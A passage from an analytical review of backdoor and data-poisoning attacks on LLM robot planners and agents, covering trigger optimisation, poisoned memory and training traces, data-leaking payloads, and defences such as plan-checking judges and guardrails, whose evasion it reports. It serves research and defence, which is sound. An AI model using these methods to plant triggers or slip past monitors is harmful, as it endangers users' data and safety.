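Here $g_i$ is random noise, and an ordinary draw would pick the token with the highest total $\log \pi_i + g_i$. The temperature $T$ controls how widely the weight is spread across tokens. Suppose three tokens have totals of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1. At $T=1$ their weights are 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, and a small change in any probability shifts all three. At $T=0.1$ the weights are 0.95, 0.05 and almost zero, which is close to an ordinary draw. MuTRAP gives the model only the winning token but calculates the update as though it had used the weights. *BadPrompt* (2022) had already used the Gumbel-softmax to pick triggers for a backdoored soft prompt, but from a prepared list of candidates.

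The first objective contains no ordinary examples, so a soft prompt that produced the payload for every input would satisfy it perfectly. The choice of trigger would then make no difference to the loss, and $\pi$ would get no more useful updates. Presumably the probabilities change most early in training, before the soft prompt can produce the payload by itself.

In the second stage, Al Nahian and colleagues draw several triggers $t_1, \dots, t_p$ from the finished table, fix them, and train the soft prompt on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples:

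$$\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_P(q),\, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{q,i}\big[\mathcal{L}(M_P(q+t_i),\, r^*)\big].$$

The first term trains the model to give the correct plan $y$ when the task name appears alone. The second trains it to give the payload when any of the chosen triggers follows the task name. Neither term covers a task name followed by some other word.

The 2025 paper gives "herical" and "Imposedolis" as examples of triggers, which nobody is likely to type by accident. They would also be easy to catch, because household instructions are only a few words long and a spelling checker could flag any word not in its dictionary. Such a filter would also lose some useful words, but this would be a much smaller problem for a household robot than for a driving model.

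### What the scores count

Across seven models, MuTRAP's ASR ranged from 97.3% to 100%, and clean accuracy was at least 99.4%. Both measures differ from the usual ones.

The attack success rate (ASR) gives partial credit. The main payload in the 2025 paper has three steps (find a knife, grab it, and cut a hand), and a plan with two of them counts as two-thirds of a success. For a three-step payload, an ASR of 97.3% means that 2.7% of the steps were missing. If each faulty plan lacked one step, 8.1% of the plans were faulty; if each lacked all three, 2.7% were. Between 91.9% and 97.3% of the plans therefore contained the whole payload. Partial credit also makes the comparison with a clean model more important than usual, because any sensible plan for chopping vegetables includes finding and grabbing a knife, which already earns two-thirds credit.

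Clean accuracy measures only whether ordinary plans are free of the harmful steps, so a robot that did nothing would score 100%. To test whether the robot still does its job, Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six tasks in the simulator in 2025. With Llama-2, the clean model reached the goal 68.8% of the time on average, and the backdoored model 70.7%.

Scores on some individual tasks changed much more than the averages. With the backdoor, Llama-2's score fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on working at a computer and from 91.4% to 69.9% on reading a book, while its score on watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. With 65 to 128 trials per task, these changes are too large to be explained by chance in the trials. But two clean soft prompts trained from different random starting points might differ just as much, and without that comparison it's hard to say whether the backdoor did any harm.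 An owner who cared about one particular task could well notice a difference.

Different triggers can also have different payloads. When the payload was cutting a hand for one trigger and putting a cat on a lit stove for another, each trigger had an ASR of 99.1%. Being able to assign different payloads is the best argument for having many triggers. Al Nahian and colleagues point out that the same robot might work in a kitchen or a hospital, and an attacker might want a different payload in each.

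### Learned against hand-picked triggers

Learning the triggers takes an extra stage of training, so it should have some advantage over picking words by hand. Al Nahian and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT2-Large, the smallest model in the 2025 experiments, with a poison rate of 1%. With ten triggers, the worst learned trigger had an ASR of 97.5%, compared with 86.7% for the worst hand-picked one. The worst trigger's ASR matters if each trigger has its own payload, but an attacker with a single payload could just use the best trigger.

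The false trigger rates were much further apart. On prompts with some other word in the trigger's place, the payload appeared 2.5% of the time with learned triggers and 71.6% with hand-picked ones. With twenty triggers, the rates were 1.6% and 40.3%. At a false trigger rate of 71.6%, people would soon discover the backdoor, since a request like "make coffee please" might set it off.

Even a 2.5% misfire rate is high for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. An auditor who knew none of the triggers could add a random word to each of 100 instructions and would have a $1 - 0.975^{100} \approx 92\%$ chance of seeing the payload at least once, if the added words resembled the tested ones and the misfires were independent.

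Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because hand-picked words have little in common, so the model learns to react to any word in that position. Learned triggers come from one distribution, which gives the model a narrower pattern to recognise.

This explanation doesn't predict the fall in the false trigger rate from 71.6% to 40.3%, though it sounds reasonable. A model trained on twenty unrelated words should learn to "react to anything here" at least as well as one trained on ten, so the rate should have stayed the same or risen. The amount of poisoned data might account for the fall. If the 1% applied to each trigger separately, doubling the triggers also doubled the poisoned examples, which may have helped the model learn the individual words. If the 1% covered all the triggers together, each word had half as many examples, and the fall is even harder to explain.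 The choice of words in each set could also have caused it. The evidence is limited to one small model from 2019 and two list lengths.

A Cambridge experiment also counts against the general explanation that unrelated triggers teach a model to react to anything. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models that classify text, including film reviews, to react to three unrelated, hand-picked names. In the Llama model, each name had an attack success rate of about 88% to 91%. An untrained name, "Tom Jerry", produced the payload label on 21.0% of inputs, compared with 19.9% in a model with only one trigger. Both figures are close to the models' ordinary error rate.

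These models had three triggers rather than ten and did a different task, but the most interesting difference may be in the ordinary examples. Film reviews are full of names, so a model trained on them sees many names that don't change the label. MuTRAP's ordinary examples have nothing after the task name, so the second objective never penalises the model for reacting to a harmless word there. A model that reacted to any word in that position would still satisfy the objective. Yang, Lin and colleagues had reduced false triggers in text classifiers by training on fragments of the trigger with the correct label, and BALD's near misses did the same for the roadside bin. Adding training examples with ordinary words in MuTRAP's trigger position and the correct output might make hand-picked triggers nearly as selective as learned ones.

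The low rate for learned triggers may not extend to inputs that nearly match a trigger either. Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that training a model on several triggers with similar vectors made fragments of those triggers more likely to produce the payload label. "James" alone produced it 42.7% of the time in a model trained only on "James Bond", and 70.9% of the time in one also trained on two other triggers with very similar vectors. If MuTRAP's learned triggers resemble one another, as the explanation implies, the model may ignore most words but react to any word with a vector similar to theirs.

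The learned triggers misfired far less than the hand-picked words in this experiment, but it's unclear whether learning them was the reason. They may be stranger strings, and that alone could make them easier to tell apart from other text. Testing random two-token strings would help separate the two effects.

### One run with a toy hand

Al Nahian and colleagues also ran a poisoned plan on a real robot, an industrial arm on a wheeled base with a camera overhead. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. They instructed the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger "cf". The robot found the apple, put it on the board, picked up the knife and brought it to the toy hand. *Demo Videos of MuTRAP* has videos of one malicious run and one benign run without the trigger.

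A single staged run can show that the planner's output is executable. In this run, the words in the plan corresponded to movements the robot could make, and nothing between the planner and the arm stopped them. The physical test matters because a plan that looks alarming on screen might fail at the first step in a real room.

A single run doesn't show how often the attack would work. The researchers had also put a hand within reach and given the robot a way to carry out "cut hand". A commercial robot might not have that command, and its arm might stop when it touches a person. The trigger "cf" is a meaningless two-letter string like those Kurita and colleagues chose manually in 2020, so the researchers may not have tested a learned trigger in this run.

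### Checking the plan instead of the words

The robot's plan began with reasonable steps for serving the apple. A defence that reads the plan could catch the harmful steps that follow without knowing the trigger, or even that there is one. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, describes such a defence. It uses a second language model as a judge, which can stop the robot before it carries out a harmful action.

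PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the room. The judge then receives one action at a time, along with the current state of the room and earlier actions, and labels it "malicious" or "not malicious". If the action passes, another call to the model updates the state. This record is meant to catch harm that builds up over several steps. For example, pouring bleach into a cup, moving the cup to a table and later serving coffee in it may each look innocent, especially with other chores in between.

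For the tests, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary VirtualHome plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a list of 91 they had written. In the easy cases the harmful actions are consecutive, and in the hard ones at least five harmless steps separate them. The full dataset, HarmPlan, contains 1,438 plans, according to the *PROTEA* project page.

The paper compares PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the judge reads the whole plan and the full room description at once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge flags. All figures are percentages.

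| Judge | Whole plan: precision | Whole plan: recall | PROTEA: precision | PROTEA: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 85.6 |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 | 68.9 | 94.6 |

For these three judges, checking plans step by step worked worse than reading them whole. It caught about as many harmful plans but raised many more false alarms, such as objecting to a robot approaching a bin or throwing away clean towels. If HarmPlan includes all 750 original plans, the other 688 are harmful, and Grok-3-mini's figures imply that it wrongly stopped about 7% of harmless plans when it read them whole and 39% when it went step by step, which is too many for a household to tolerate.

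PROTEA did help the three judges that performed poorly on whole plans. Phi-4 and Mixtral-8x22B had caught only about half of the harmful plans, and LLaMA3.3-70B had caught 78.7%. Removing irrelevant objects raised recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and Altaweel and colleagues found that the full method worked best for these three models. They recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. For judges that can already follow a long plan, the simple check did better in the table.

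False alarms would be a nuisance even with the best precision in the table, which GPT-OSS-120B achieved when reading whole plans. By the same calculation, it would have stopped about 3% of harmless plans, or about four a week for a robot that does 20 jobs a day. In a home that nobody was attacking, almost all alarms would be false.

None of the harmful plans in HarmPlan came from MuTRAP, so these figures don't measure how well PROTEA stops MuTRAP. They probably give a fair idea of how well it would catch the published payloads, since HarmPlan also includes a cat on a stove, and the harm in a knife to the hand is obvious. But an attacker can choose the payload, and all the judges had most trouble with the loss of important items, such as keys or a phone in the bin, where the action is ordinary and the harm depends on what the object is worth.

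The judge also has to be free of the backdoor. This is fairly easy with MuTRAP because the backdoor rule is only in the soft prompt. The same frozen model on the same server would be a clean judge if queried without that prompt, though it might not judge very well.

### Optimising a trigger for an agent's memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also uses gradients to search for a trigger, but it doesn't train a model. It puts a few poisoned records into the memory from which an agent retrieves past cases. The agent treats the retrieved cases as worked examples, and if they all recommend a sudden stop, the agent will often stop.

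BALD's retrieval attack often failed on nuScenes because the software did not retrieve the poisoned document. AgentPoison's trigger addresses exactly this step. Adding it to any request should move the request's vector into an otherwise empty region, where the only stored records nearby are the attacker's. The objective is

$$\min_t\ \mathcal{L}_{uni}(t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cpt}(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{tar}(t) \le \eta_{tar},\ \ \mathcal{L}_{coh}(t) \le \eta_{coh}.$$

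The uniqueness loss $\mathcal{L}_{uni}$ falls as triggered requests move away from clusters of ordinary ones. The compactness loss $\mathcal{L}_{cpt}$ falls as triggered requests move closer together, and $\lambda$ balances the two losses. The constraint on $\mathcal{L}_{tar}$ requires the payload to be likely enough once the records are in the prompt, and the constraint on $\mathcal{L}_{coh}$ requires the text to read smoothly. MuTRAP keeps probabilities for the whole vocabulary, whereas AgentPoison starts from complete triggers and repeatedly swaps one token, using the gradient to estimate which swaps are worth trying.

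Chen and colleagues added 20 poisoned experiences to a driving agent's store of about 23,000, less than 0.1%. With GPT-3.5 and one type of retriever, the agent retrieved only poisoned examples in 80.0% of triggered tests. When this happened, it chose the sudden stop 68.5% of the time. The intended final result, such as a collision, followed in 56.8% of all triggered tests. On tests without the trigger, accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 91.6% without the attack.

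The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but that matches the retrieval success rate, which averaged 81.2% across three kinds of agent. The end-to-end average was 62.6%, and some of those successes may be ordinary errors. On a question-answering task with LLaMA3, retrieval succeeded 58.4% of the time and then led to the target action 22.5% of the time. Together, those rates imply an end-to-end rate of about 13%, but the reported rate was 72.3%. The same agent answered only 47.5% of questions correctly without an attack, so many of the reported successes were probably mistakes it would have made anyway.

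AgentPoison gives a clearer reason to optimise a trigger than MuTRAP does. In the same driving test, its optimised trigger achieved full retrieval 80.0% of the time, which fell to 57.4% without the uniqueness loss. A phrase proposed by a language model, as in BadChain, achieved only 43.2%. AgentPoison's retriever is fixed, so the attacker has to find words that already move the retriever's vectors in the right direction. MuTRAP's attacker trains the soft prompt to respond to the trigger, which can attach a payload to almost any word.

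Removing MuTRAP means training a new soft prompt, whereas AgentPoison can be removed by finding and deleting the poisoned records. Even with those records in place, AgentPoison's attacker still has to get the optimised trigger into a request. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer test of memory poisoning, covers attacks that don't need this step. The poison arrives in the result of a tool call, the agent's memory system may save it at the end of the session, and later sessions can retrieve it in response to requests that the attacker has not touched.

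## Shopping, web and coding agents trained on poisoned data

Deleting poisoned records cleans an agent's memory, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from training on such records. Developers increasingly train shopping, web and coding agents on recordings of other agents at work, so anyone who can influence those recordings may be able to plant a backdoor in the model's weights.

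### Sneakers, brands and hidden buttons

The "sneakers" trigger comes from an early experiment of this kind. In 2024 Yang, Bi and colleagues trained Meta's LLaMA2 to shop in WebShop, a simulated online store. The payload was to search only for Adidas products when a customer asked for sneakers. Yang and colleagues added between 5 and 50 poisoned examples to about 350 ordinary shopping examples. On 100 requests for sneakers, the ASR was 37% with 5 poisoned examples, 73% with 20 and 100% with 40.

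They then moved the trigger from the request to the search results. This agent searched the whole store as usual, but if the results included Adidas sneakers, it bought them without considering whether another pair was better. This behavior was harder to teach, and ASR reached only 78% with 50 poisoned examples. Clean models also bought Adidas sneakers in 7% to 9% of tests, because they are sometimes the right choice.

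Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) found no such difficulty in *BadAgent*. They planted backdoors in three models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. For an agent that runs commands on a computer, the trigger was a phrase in the user's instruction, and ASR was 85% to 100%. For a web agent, the trigger was an invisible button on the page, and for a shopping agent, it was a particular product in the store. ASR for these two was 91% to 100%. An added button is probably easier to learn than one brand name among many, and *BadAgent* also used much more poison. The paper gives the poison rate as 50% in its text but 100% in a table of the same runs. Yang and colleagues poisoned 12.5% of the shopping examples in their largest test.

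A trigger on a page also has to stay in the agent's context long enough to take effect. In tests with a GPT-based agent, *BackdoorAgent* found that the trigger persisted in 78% of attacks through memory, 60% through tools and 44% through planning.

The Adidas payload made purchases match customers' requests less well, but an owner who counted only completed purchases would have preferred the backdoored agent. WebShop gives each purchase a reward based on how well it matches the request. On sneaker requests, the backdoored agent's average reward was 48.3, compared with 61.8 for a clean model trained with the same number of extra examples. But the backdoored agent completed 94% of those requests, while the clean model completed 84%.

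Yang and colleagues also tested the agent that always uses the attacker's translation tool, where the payload changes only an intermediate step. They counted the runs that used only that tool and, separately, the runs that called it at least once. The second count is the right one if the attacker runs the tool and wants to read the text, because a single call lets them do so.

### Triggers that have to arrive in order

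A shopping task takes several steps, and an attacker may want control of all of them without the payload going off by accident. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, trained agents to require a series of triggers. The payload was to buy the most expensive item in the store. A rare two-letter token in the request sets off the first malicious step, and text on the next two pages sets off the second and third. The agent should take malicious step $k$ only if

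$$w_k \in o \quad \text{and} \quad S = \{w_1, \dots, w_{k-1}\}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the trigger for that step, $o$ is the text the agent currently sees, and $S$ is the set of triggers it has already met and acted on. If a trigger is missing or comes too early, the agent is trained to go back a step.

The attacker only has to deliver the first trigger. Qiu and colleagues followed the malicious path through the store and chose the later triggers from text that appears along it. Once the agent takes the first wrong step, it encounters the next trigger in the store itself.

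In four text models, ASR was between 95% and 100% at every step. When only part of the chain was present, the false trigger rate was usually zero and never above 4%. This tests near misses much better than most backdoor papers do. However, an auditor who found only the first token would still see the agent start to misbehave, because that token alone triggers the first malicious step. Results for a model that also reads images are less clear, because its ASR at the third step is 100% in one table and 75% in a more detailed one.

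### Three ways into the training pipeline

All of these attackers write the training data or train the model themselves. An attacker has less control but more places to interfere when a developer buys data from several suppliers or records it from live websites. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, compared three of those places.

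The study's training data consists of traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. In direct poisoning, the attacker supplies some of them. Each poisoned trace looks normal except at one point, where the trigger appears and the agent responds with a harmful action.

In environment poisoning, the attacker never touches the dataset. The developer sends out a strong model, the teacher, to do tasks on websites or with software tools, and records what it does. These traces then become training data for a cheaper model, the student. The attacker controls one of the websites or tools and places a prompt injection there. Boisvert and colleagues write the altered observation as

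$$o^\dagger = (o, t, j), \qquad \pi_\sigma(o^\dagger) = a^\dagger \ \text{with high probability},$$

where $o$ is the ordinary content, $t$ the trigger, $j$ the injected instructions, $\pi_\sigma$ the teacher and $a^\dagger$ the harmful action. The teacher obeys, the developer records its obedience as a good example, and the student learns to do the same. Many developers keep only traces in which the agent finished its task, but that filter would not help here, because an agent can leak a customer's details and then finish the task perfectly well.

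In the base-model route, the attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor. The developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data, and the attacker relies on the backdoor surviving this training.

Boisvert and colleagues tested all three on two benchmarks. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and calls tools to look up or change orders. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model produced about 4,000 successful retail traces for training, and the test had 115 retail tasks. In WebArena, the agent uses working copies of websites. The training set had about 45,000 examples, and the test had 165 tasks.

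The payload made the agent send private information to the attacker's server, namely the customer's details in τ-bench and the user's goal in WebArena. For direct poisoning, the trigger was harmless text, either a notice in a customer record or a hidden passage on a web page. The web agent could only click, type and navigate, so the researchers had to add a command for calling outside services.

### From 80 examples to 100%

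With direct poisoning, Boisvert and colleagues got an ASR above 80% at a poison rate of 2%, which would be about 80 traces in the τ-bench data or 900 examples in WebArena's. At 5%, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 leaked data on more than 99% of triggered tasks in both benchmarks.

A smaller model was harder to poison, so the headline figure depends on the model. The three-billion-parameter version reached 47% on τ-bench at a poison rate of 5% and 99.7% at 25%. None of the τ-bench models leaked anything in the runs without a trigger, and with 345 runs per model, the true leak rate on such tasks is probably below about 1%. Those runs contain ordinary customer records, so they are weak evidence of how the models would respond to a notice worded almost like the trigger.

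The backdoor also carried over when Boisvert and colleagues tested the models trained on retail tasks on an airline's customer service tasks. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the larger model leaked data on 82% of triggered tasks, but the smaller one did so on only 1%. With half of its training data poisoned, the smaller model leaked data on 55%.

Environment poisoning reached an ASR of 100% on τ-bench with 200 poisoned examples out of about 4,000. On WebArena it reached 91.7% with 1,242 out of about 54,000. Unlike the results for the direct route, these figures need correcting, because the injected instructions served as the trigger at test time and some models follow such instructions without any poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the student model already followed them in 17% of τ-bench tests and 41% of WebArena tests, so training added roughly 83 points on τ-bench and 51 on WebArena.

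This makes the result something between a backdoor and training to obey prompt injections, because a true trigger wouldn't change a clean model's behaviour. The experiment does support the most worrying part of the claim, that an injection aimed at a teacher can make later models more likely to obey the same text. It doesn't establish that the harmless part, $t$, would set off the payload without the attacker's instructions. That attack would be much stealthier, and testing $t$ alone would be a simple way to check whether it works.

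For the base-model route, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean examples, up to 5,000 for τ-bench. ASR stayed above 90% on τ-bench and near 100% on WebArena. The full fine-tuning on τ-bench was fairly gentle, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment) one tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor. Wang and colleagues also found in 2024 that ASR stayed at 90% or more after clean fine-tuning.

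### Does a backdoored agent really work better?

Boisvert and colleagues argue that better performance hides the backdoor. The poisoned agents completed far more ordinary tasks than the original model, so a developer would see no reason to investigate. But the main tables compare a fine-tuned, poisoned model with one that was not fine-tuned. Almost any training on successful traces should help with the task, whether or not some are poisoned.

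The appendix has the fairer comparison, with a model fine-tuned on clean data. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks each model completed, with the attack success rate (ASR) in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | No fine-tuning | Clean fine-tuning | 5% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, τ-bench | 9.0 | 36.8 | 33.0 (47.0) | 34.5 (99.7) | 29.6 (100) |
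| Qwen 2.5 7B, τ-bench | 22.6 | 41.7 | 35.4 (99.7) | 36.5 (100) | 39.1 (100) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, WebArena | 11.1 | 17.5 | 17.1 (99.0) | 18.0 (100) | 16.2 (39.8) |

The improvement comes from fine-tuning, and the poison seems to reduce it slightly on τ-bench. All six poisoned τ-bench models scored lower than their clean counterparts, by 2 to 7 points. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so most of the individual gaps could be chance. The six results are also not independent, because the three models in each row are compared with the same clean score. If that score was high by chance, all three would look worse. On WebArena there is no clear difference. The τ-bench model poisoned through the environment completed 43.8% of tasks, two points more than the clean model, but that gap could also be chance.

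So the backdoor did not make these agents better, but a weaker version of the masking argument still holds. A developer who has bought a set of traces would naturally compare the new model with the old one and see an improvement from 22.6% to between 35% and 39%. To notice that the new score was a few points lower than it could have been, they would need a second model trained on data they trusted, and if they had enough of that data, they might not have bought the traces.

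The WebArena model trained on 50% poisoned data had an ASR of only 39.8%, far below the models trained on less poison. Boisvert and colleagues explain that they kept the saved version of each model that completed the most ordinary tasks, as a developer would, and that other versions from the same run had an ASR of 100%. Choosing for ordinary performance removed much of the backdoor here but not at 5% or 25% poison, so it isn't a reliable defense.

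*Chain-of-Trigger* claims that the backdoor "paradoxically enhances" the agent, but its comparison with clean fine-tuning gives mixed results. AgentLM and AgentEvol, which had both already trained in WebShop, did better with the backdoor. AgentLM completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with 56% after clean fine-tuning, and AgentEvol completed 80%, compared with 78%. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 did worse with the backdoor. Qwen3 completed 10%, compared with 18% after clean fine-tuning, and Llama 3.1 completed 3%, compared with 6%.

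Where there was a benefit, it probably came from the examples of broken trigger chains, which teach an agent to go back a step when a page isn't what it expected, a useful skill when shopping online. AgentEvol's largest gain fits this explanation. When the researchers replaced its first page with an empty message, it completed 78% of tasks with the backdoor and 55% after clean fine-tuning. A developer could presumably teach the same skill without the malicious steps. There's little reason to credit the backdoor itself until someone trains a clean model on similar recovery examples.

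### A harmful call that looks like an ordinary one

Boisvert and colleagues tested several defences that a cautious developer might already have, including guardrails, which are separate models that check text for signs of an attack or unsafe content. The paper's 2026 revision covers four guardrails, and the results for two of them, Meta's LlamaFirewall and IBM's Granite Guardian, illustrate the problem.

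Neither LlamaFirewall nor Granite Guardian was much better than chance at filtering poisoned examples out of the training data. LlamaFirewall flagged 7.0% of the directly poisoned WebArena examples and 7.7% of the harmless ones. On τ-bench it flagged none of the poisoned examples and 1.7% of the harmless ones. At test time, a guardrail could stop the agent in the middle of a task. The attack success rate on τ-bench stayed at 100% with either guardrail, and on WebArena it fell from 100% to 81% with LlamaFirewall and 95% with Granite Guardian.

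The weight-based defence, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model most, records how strongly normal inputs activate them, and flags inputs that fall outside the normal range. It flagged every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-bench and 100% on WebArena, so on WebArena it could not distinguish triggered tasks from harmless ones.

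Boisvert and colleagues blame the calibration examples used to define "normal". For τ-bench, these were mostly general tool-use conversations, with very few about airlines, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. That explains the τ-bench result well, but it applies less clearly to WebArena, where the calibration examples and the test tasks both came from the benchmark's own websites.

They also asked OpenAI's GPT-5 models to judge the agents' behaviour. The table gives the percentage of malicious and harmless cases that each judge flagged.

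| Judge | WebArena: malicious | WebArena: harmless | τ-bench: malicious | τ-bench: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1 | 0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5 | 29.1 | 0 | 23.1 | 34.3 |

GPT-5 mini's verdicts were perfect on WebArena, but on τ-bench they were wrong so often that reversing them would have worked better. Boisvert and colleagues take this as evidence that judging an agent depends on context, and it surely does. Suppose a customer-service agent sends a name, an address and an order number to an outside server. The agent is doing its job if the server belongs to the courier, but leaking data if it belongs to a thief. The call has the same form in both cases, so a judge also needs to know what the customer asked for and which servers the company uses. A web agent that reports its user's goal to an unknown address is much easier to spot,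 because browsing rarely involves anything like that.

Part of the difference may come from the judges' instructions, which were not the same for the two benchmarks, as printed in the 2025 version of the paper. The WebArena list of things to look for included attempts to send data out, but the τ-bench list did not, though sending data out was the payload in both. The τ-bench judges might have done considerably better with the longer list. The judges were also 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at the task.

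A much simpler defence would have stopped all the tested payloads. Every one sent data to an address the attacker chose, so ordinary software outside the model, using a list of permitted addresses, would have blocked the call without anyone judging whether it looked suspicious. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker facing this restriction could pick another payload, such as deleting data, changing permissions or emailing private details through an approved service. This is a fair objection, but those actions can also be limited, which would reduce what an attacker can do.

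### Does the share or the number matter?

Researchers usually report a poison rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned, but a low rate doesn't necessarily make a dataset safe. The best evidence comes from pre-training, and it suggests that a fixed number of poisoned examples can remain dangerous as the dataset grows. An attacker who controls 200 examples could be dangerous in a set of 4 million as well as in a set of 4,000.

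In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data poisoned to make them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant this backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

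A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain a rare trigger, so they do little to contradict the rule. If 250 documents teach a model what to do after a phrase that appears nowhere else, a billion more documents without the phrase won't teach it anything about what to do after the phrase.

If this is right, a common trigger should behave differently. Plenty of ordinary shopping examples may mention sneakers, and each one that ends in a fair choice of shoe works against the Adidas rule. For such a trigger, the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the trigger should matter, rather than the share among all the data. Yang and colleagues varied this share in the translation experiment, poisoning from none to all of the 80 translation examples in a training set of about 4,000. Even when all 80 were poisoned, they made up only about 2% of the whole set.

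The agent experiments mostly don't show whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. Boisvert and colleagues kept about 4,000 clean τ-bench examples and added more poison, so the number and the share rose together. Four poisoned examples were enough for BALD, but they made up about 7.5% of a tiny training set, so either factor could explain the result. A cleaner test would fix the number of poisoned traces at 200 and vary the number of clean ones from 4,000 to 400,000.

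The figure of 250 is also not universal. Gibberish is an easy payload to learn, whereas leaking data requires the right tool call at the right moment. With about 200 poisoned traces, the ASR on retail tasks was above 99% for Qwen's seven-billion-parameter model and 47% for its three-billion-parameter model. On airline tasks, it was 82% and 1%, respectively. The training method matters too. With the same model, task and 20% poison rate, *BadAgent*'s command-running agent had an ASR of 35% with one variant of LoRA and 100% with another.

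A dataset's size offers developers little protection. An attacker who contributes a few hundred traces to a public collection may succeed no matter how many other people contribute. Knowing where each trace came from, and being able to remove everything from one supplier, is more useful than estimating what percentage of traces might be poisoned.

### Coding agents

A coding agent has permission to read a repository, edit files and run commands, so a backdoor's payload can do more harm than making a wrong purchase. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which Microsoft published in November, examines how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents act against their users. These are the direct and base-model routes of *Malice in Agentland*, applied to coding agents. The payloads include remote code execution, in which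 an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

*Kerkoporta*, which shares an author with the Microsoft study, suggests that an attacker is more likely to succeed through the checkpoint than through the training data, because the paper's backdoors failed on unfamiliar repositories at poison rates up to 10%. Few contributors to a large public dataset could supply more than 10% of its data.

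An attacker who publishes a whole model may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning a capable agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. It also reports that frontier agents can detect the attack by finding anomalous changes in the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, so an edit this small may be easier to find, particularly if the defender has the original model to compare it with.

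A coding backdoor doesn't need a trigger word either. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* trained models to repair security flaws. On most projects the models only fixed the flaw, but on Linux kernel code they also inserted one line, a harmless message standing in for something worse. They recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style. The training included other operating-system kernels as near misses, so that only Linux set off the payload. Searching the input for a strange word would find nothing, and kernel developers doing their normal work would be the people most likely to activate the backdoor.

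### Has anyone found one in use?

Researchers planted all of the backdoors described so far. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a victim discovering that an agent in use had been released with a trigger deliberately trained into it.

That is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The usual performance tests would not reveal such a rule, and if a customer-service agent leaked one person's details, its owner would probably blame a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Few victims would have a clean model to compare with the agent's. Attackers have done the equivalent with conventional software. Boisvert and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a widely used compression library that had malicious code in two versions released in 2024.

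However, an attacker who wants data from a web agent can often get it with a prompt injection, which takes little effort and no access to the model's training. The student model in the WebArena experiment followed injected instructions 41% of the time before it was poisoned. Backdoors should become more attractive to attackers as agents get better at ignoring injections, or where a target runs its own model behind strict controls.

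Environment poisoning could also happen by accident. An attacker might put an injection on a web page only to hijack agents that visit it. If a developer's teacher agent visits the page and obeys the injection, and the trace goes into a training set, the next model could learn to obey that text too. Developers who collect traces on the open web could check for this now by searching their records for actions that nobody asked the teacher to take.

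## Which words set off the behaviour

A backdoor can activate by accident in two ways. An innocent user may type the trigger, as customers asking for sneakers do, or the model may produce the payload on an input that doesn't contain the trigger. The attacker's choice of words affects how often each happens, as do people's writing habits in the first case and what the model learned in training in the second.

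### One word or five

Zhang and Pei tested triggers of different lengths in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. They fine-tuned three open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, as assistants for people who stream video, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. When triggered, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it to the attacker's server. A run counts towards the attack success rate (ASR) only if the agent makes both tool calls, first to look up the data and then to send it.

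Each trigger is a set of one to five ordinary words from the user group's field. For streamers, one trigger was "OBS" (a broadcasting program) and another was "OBS" with "Twitch". A query must contain every word in the set, but the words can appear in any order with other text between them. The ranges below cover all three models, and the ASR figures also cover all three user groups.

| Words in the trigger | ASR on 1,000 triggered queries | Accidental activation on 5,000 general queries | Expected accidents in 100,000 general queries |
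|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% | 800–1,200 |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% | 200–300 |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 100–200 |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% | 100 |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% | 100 |

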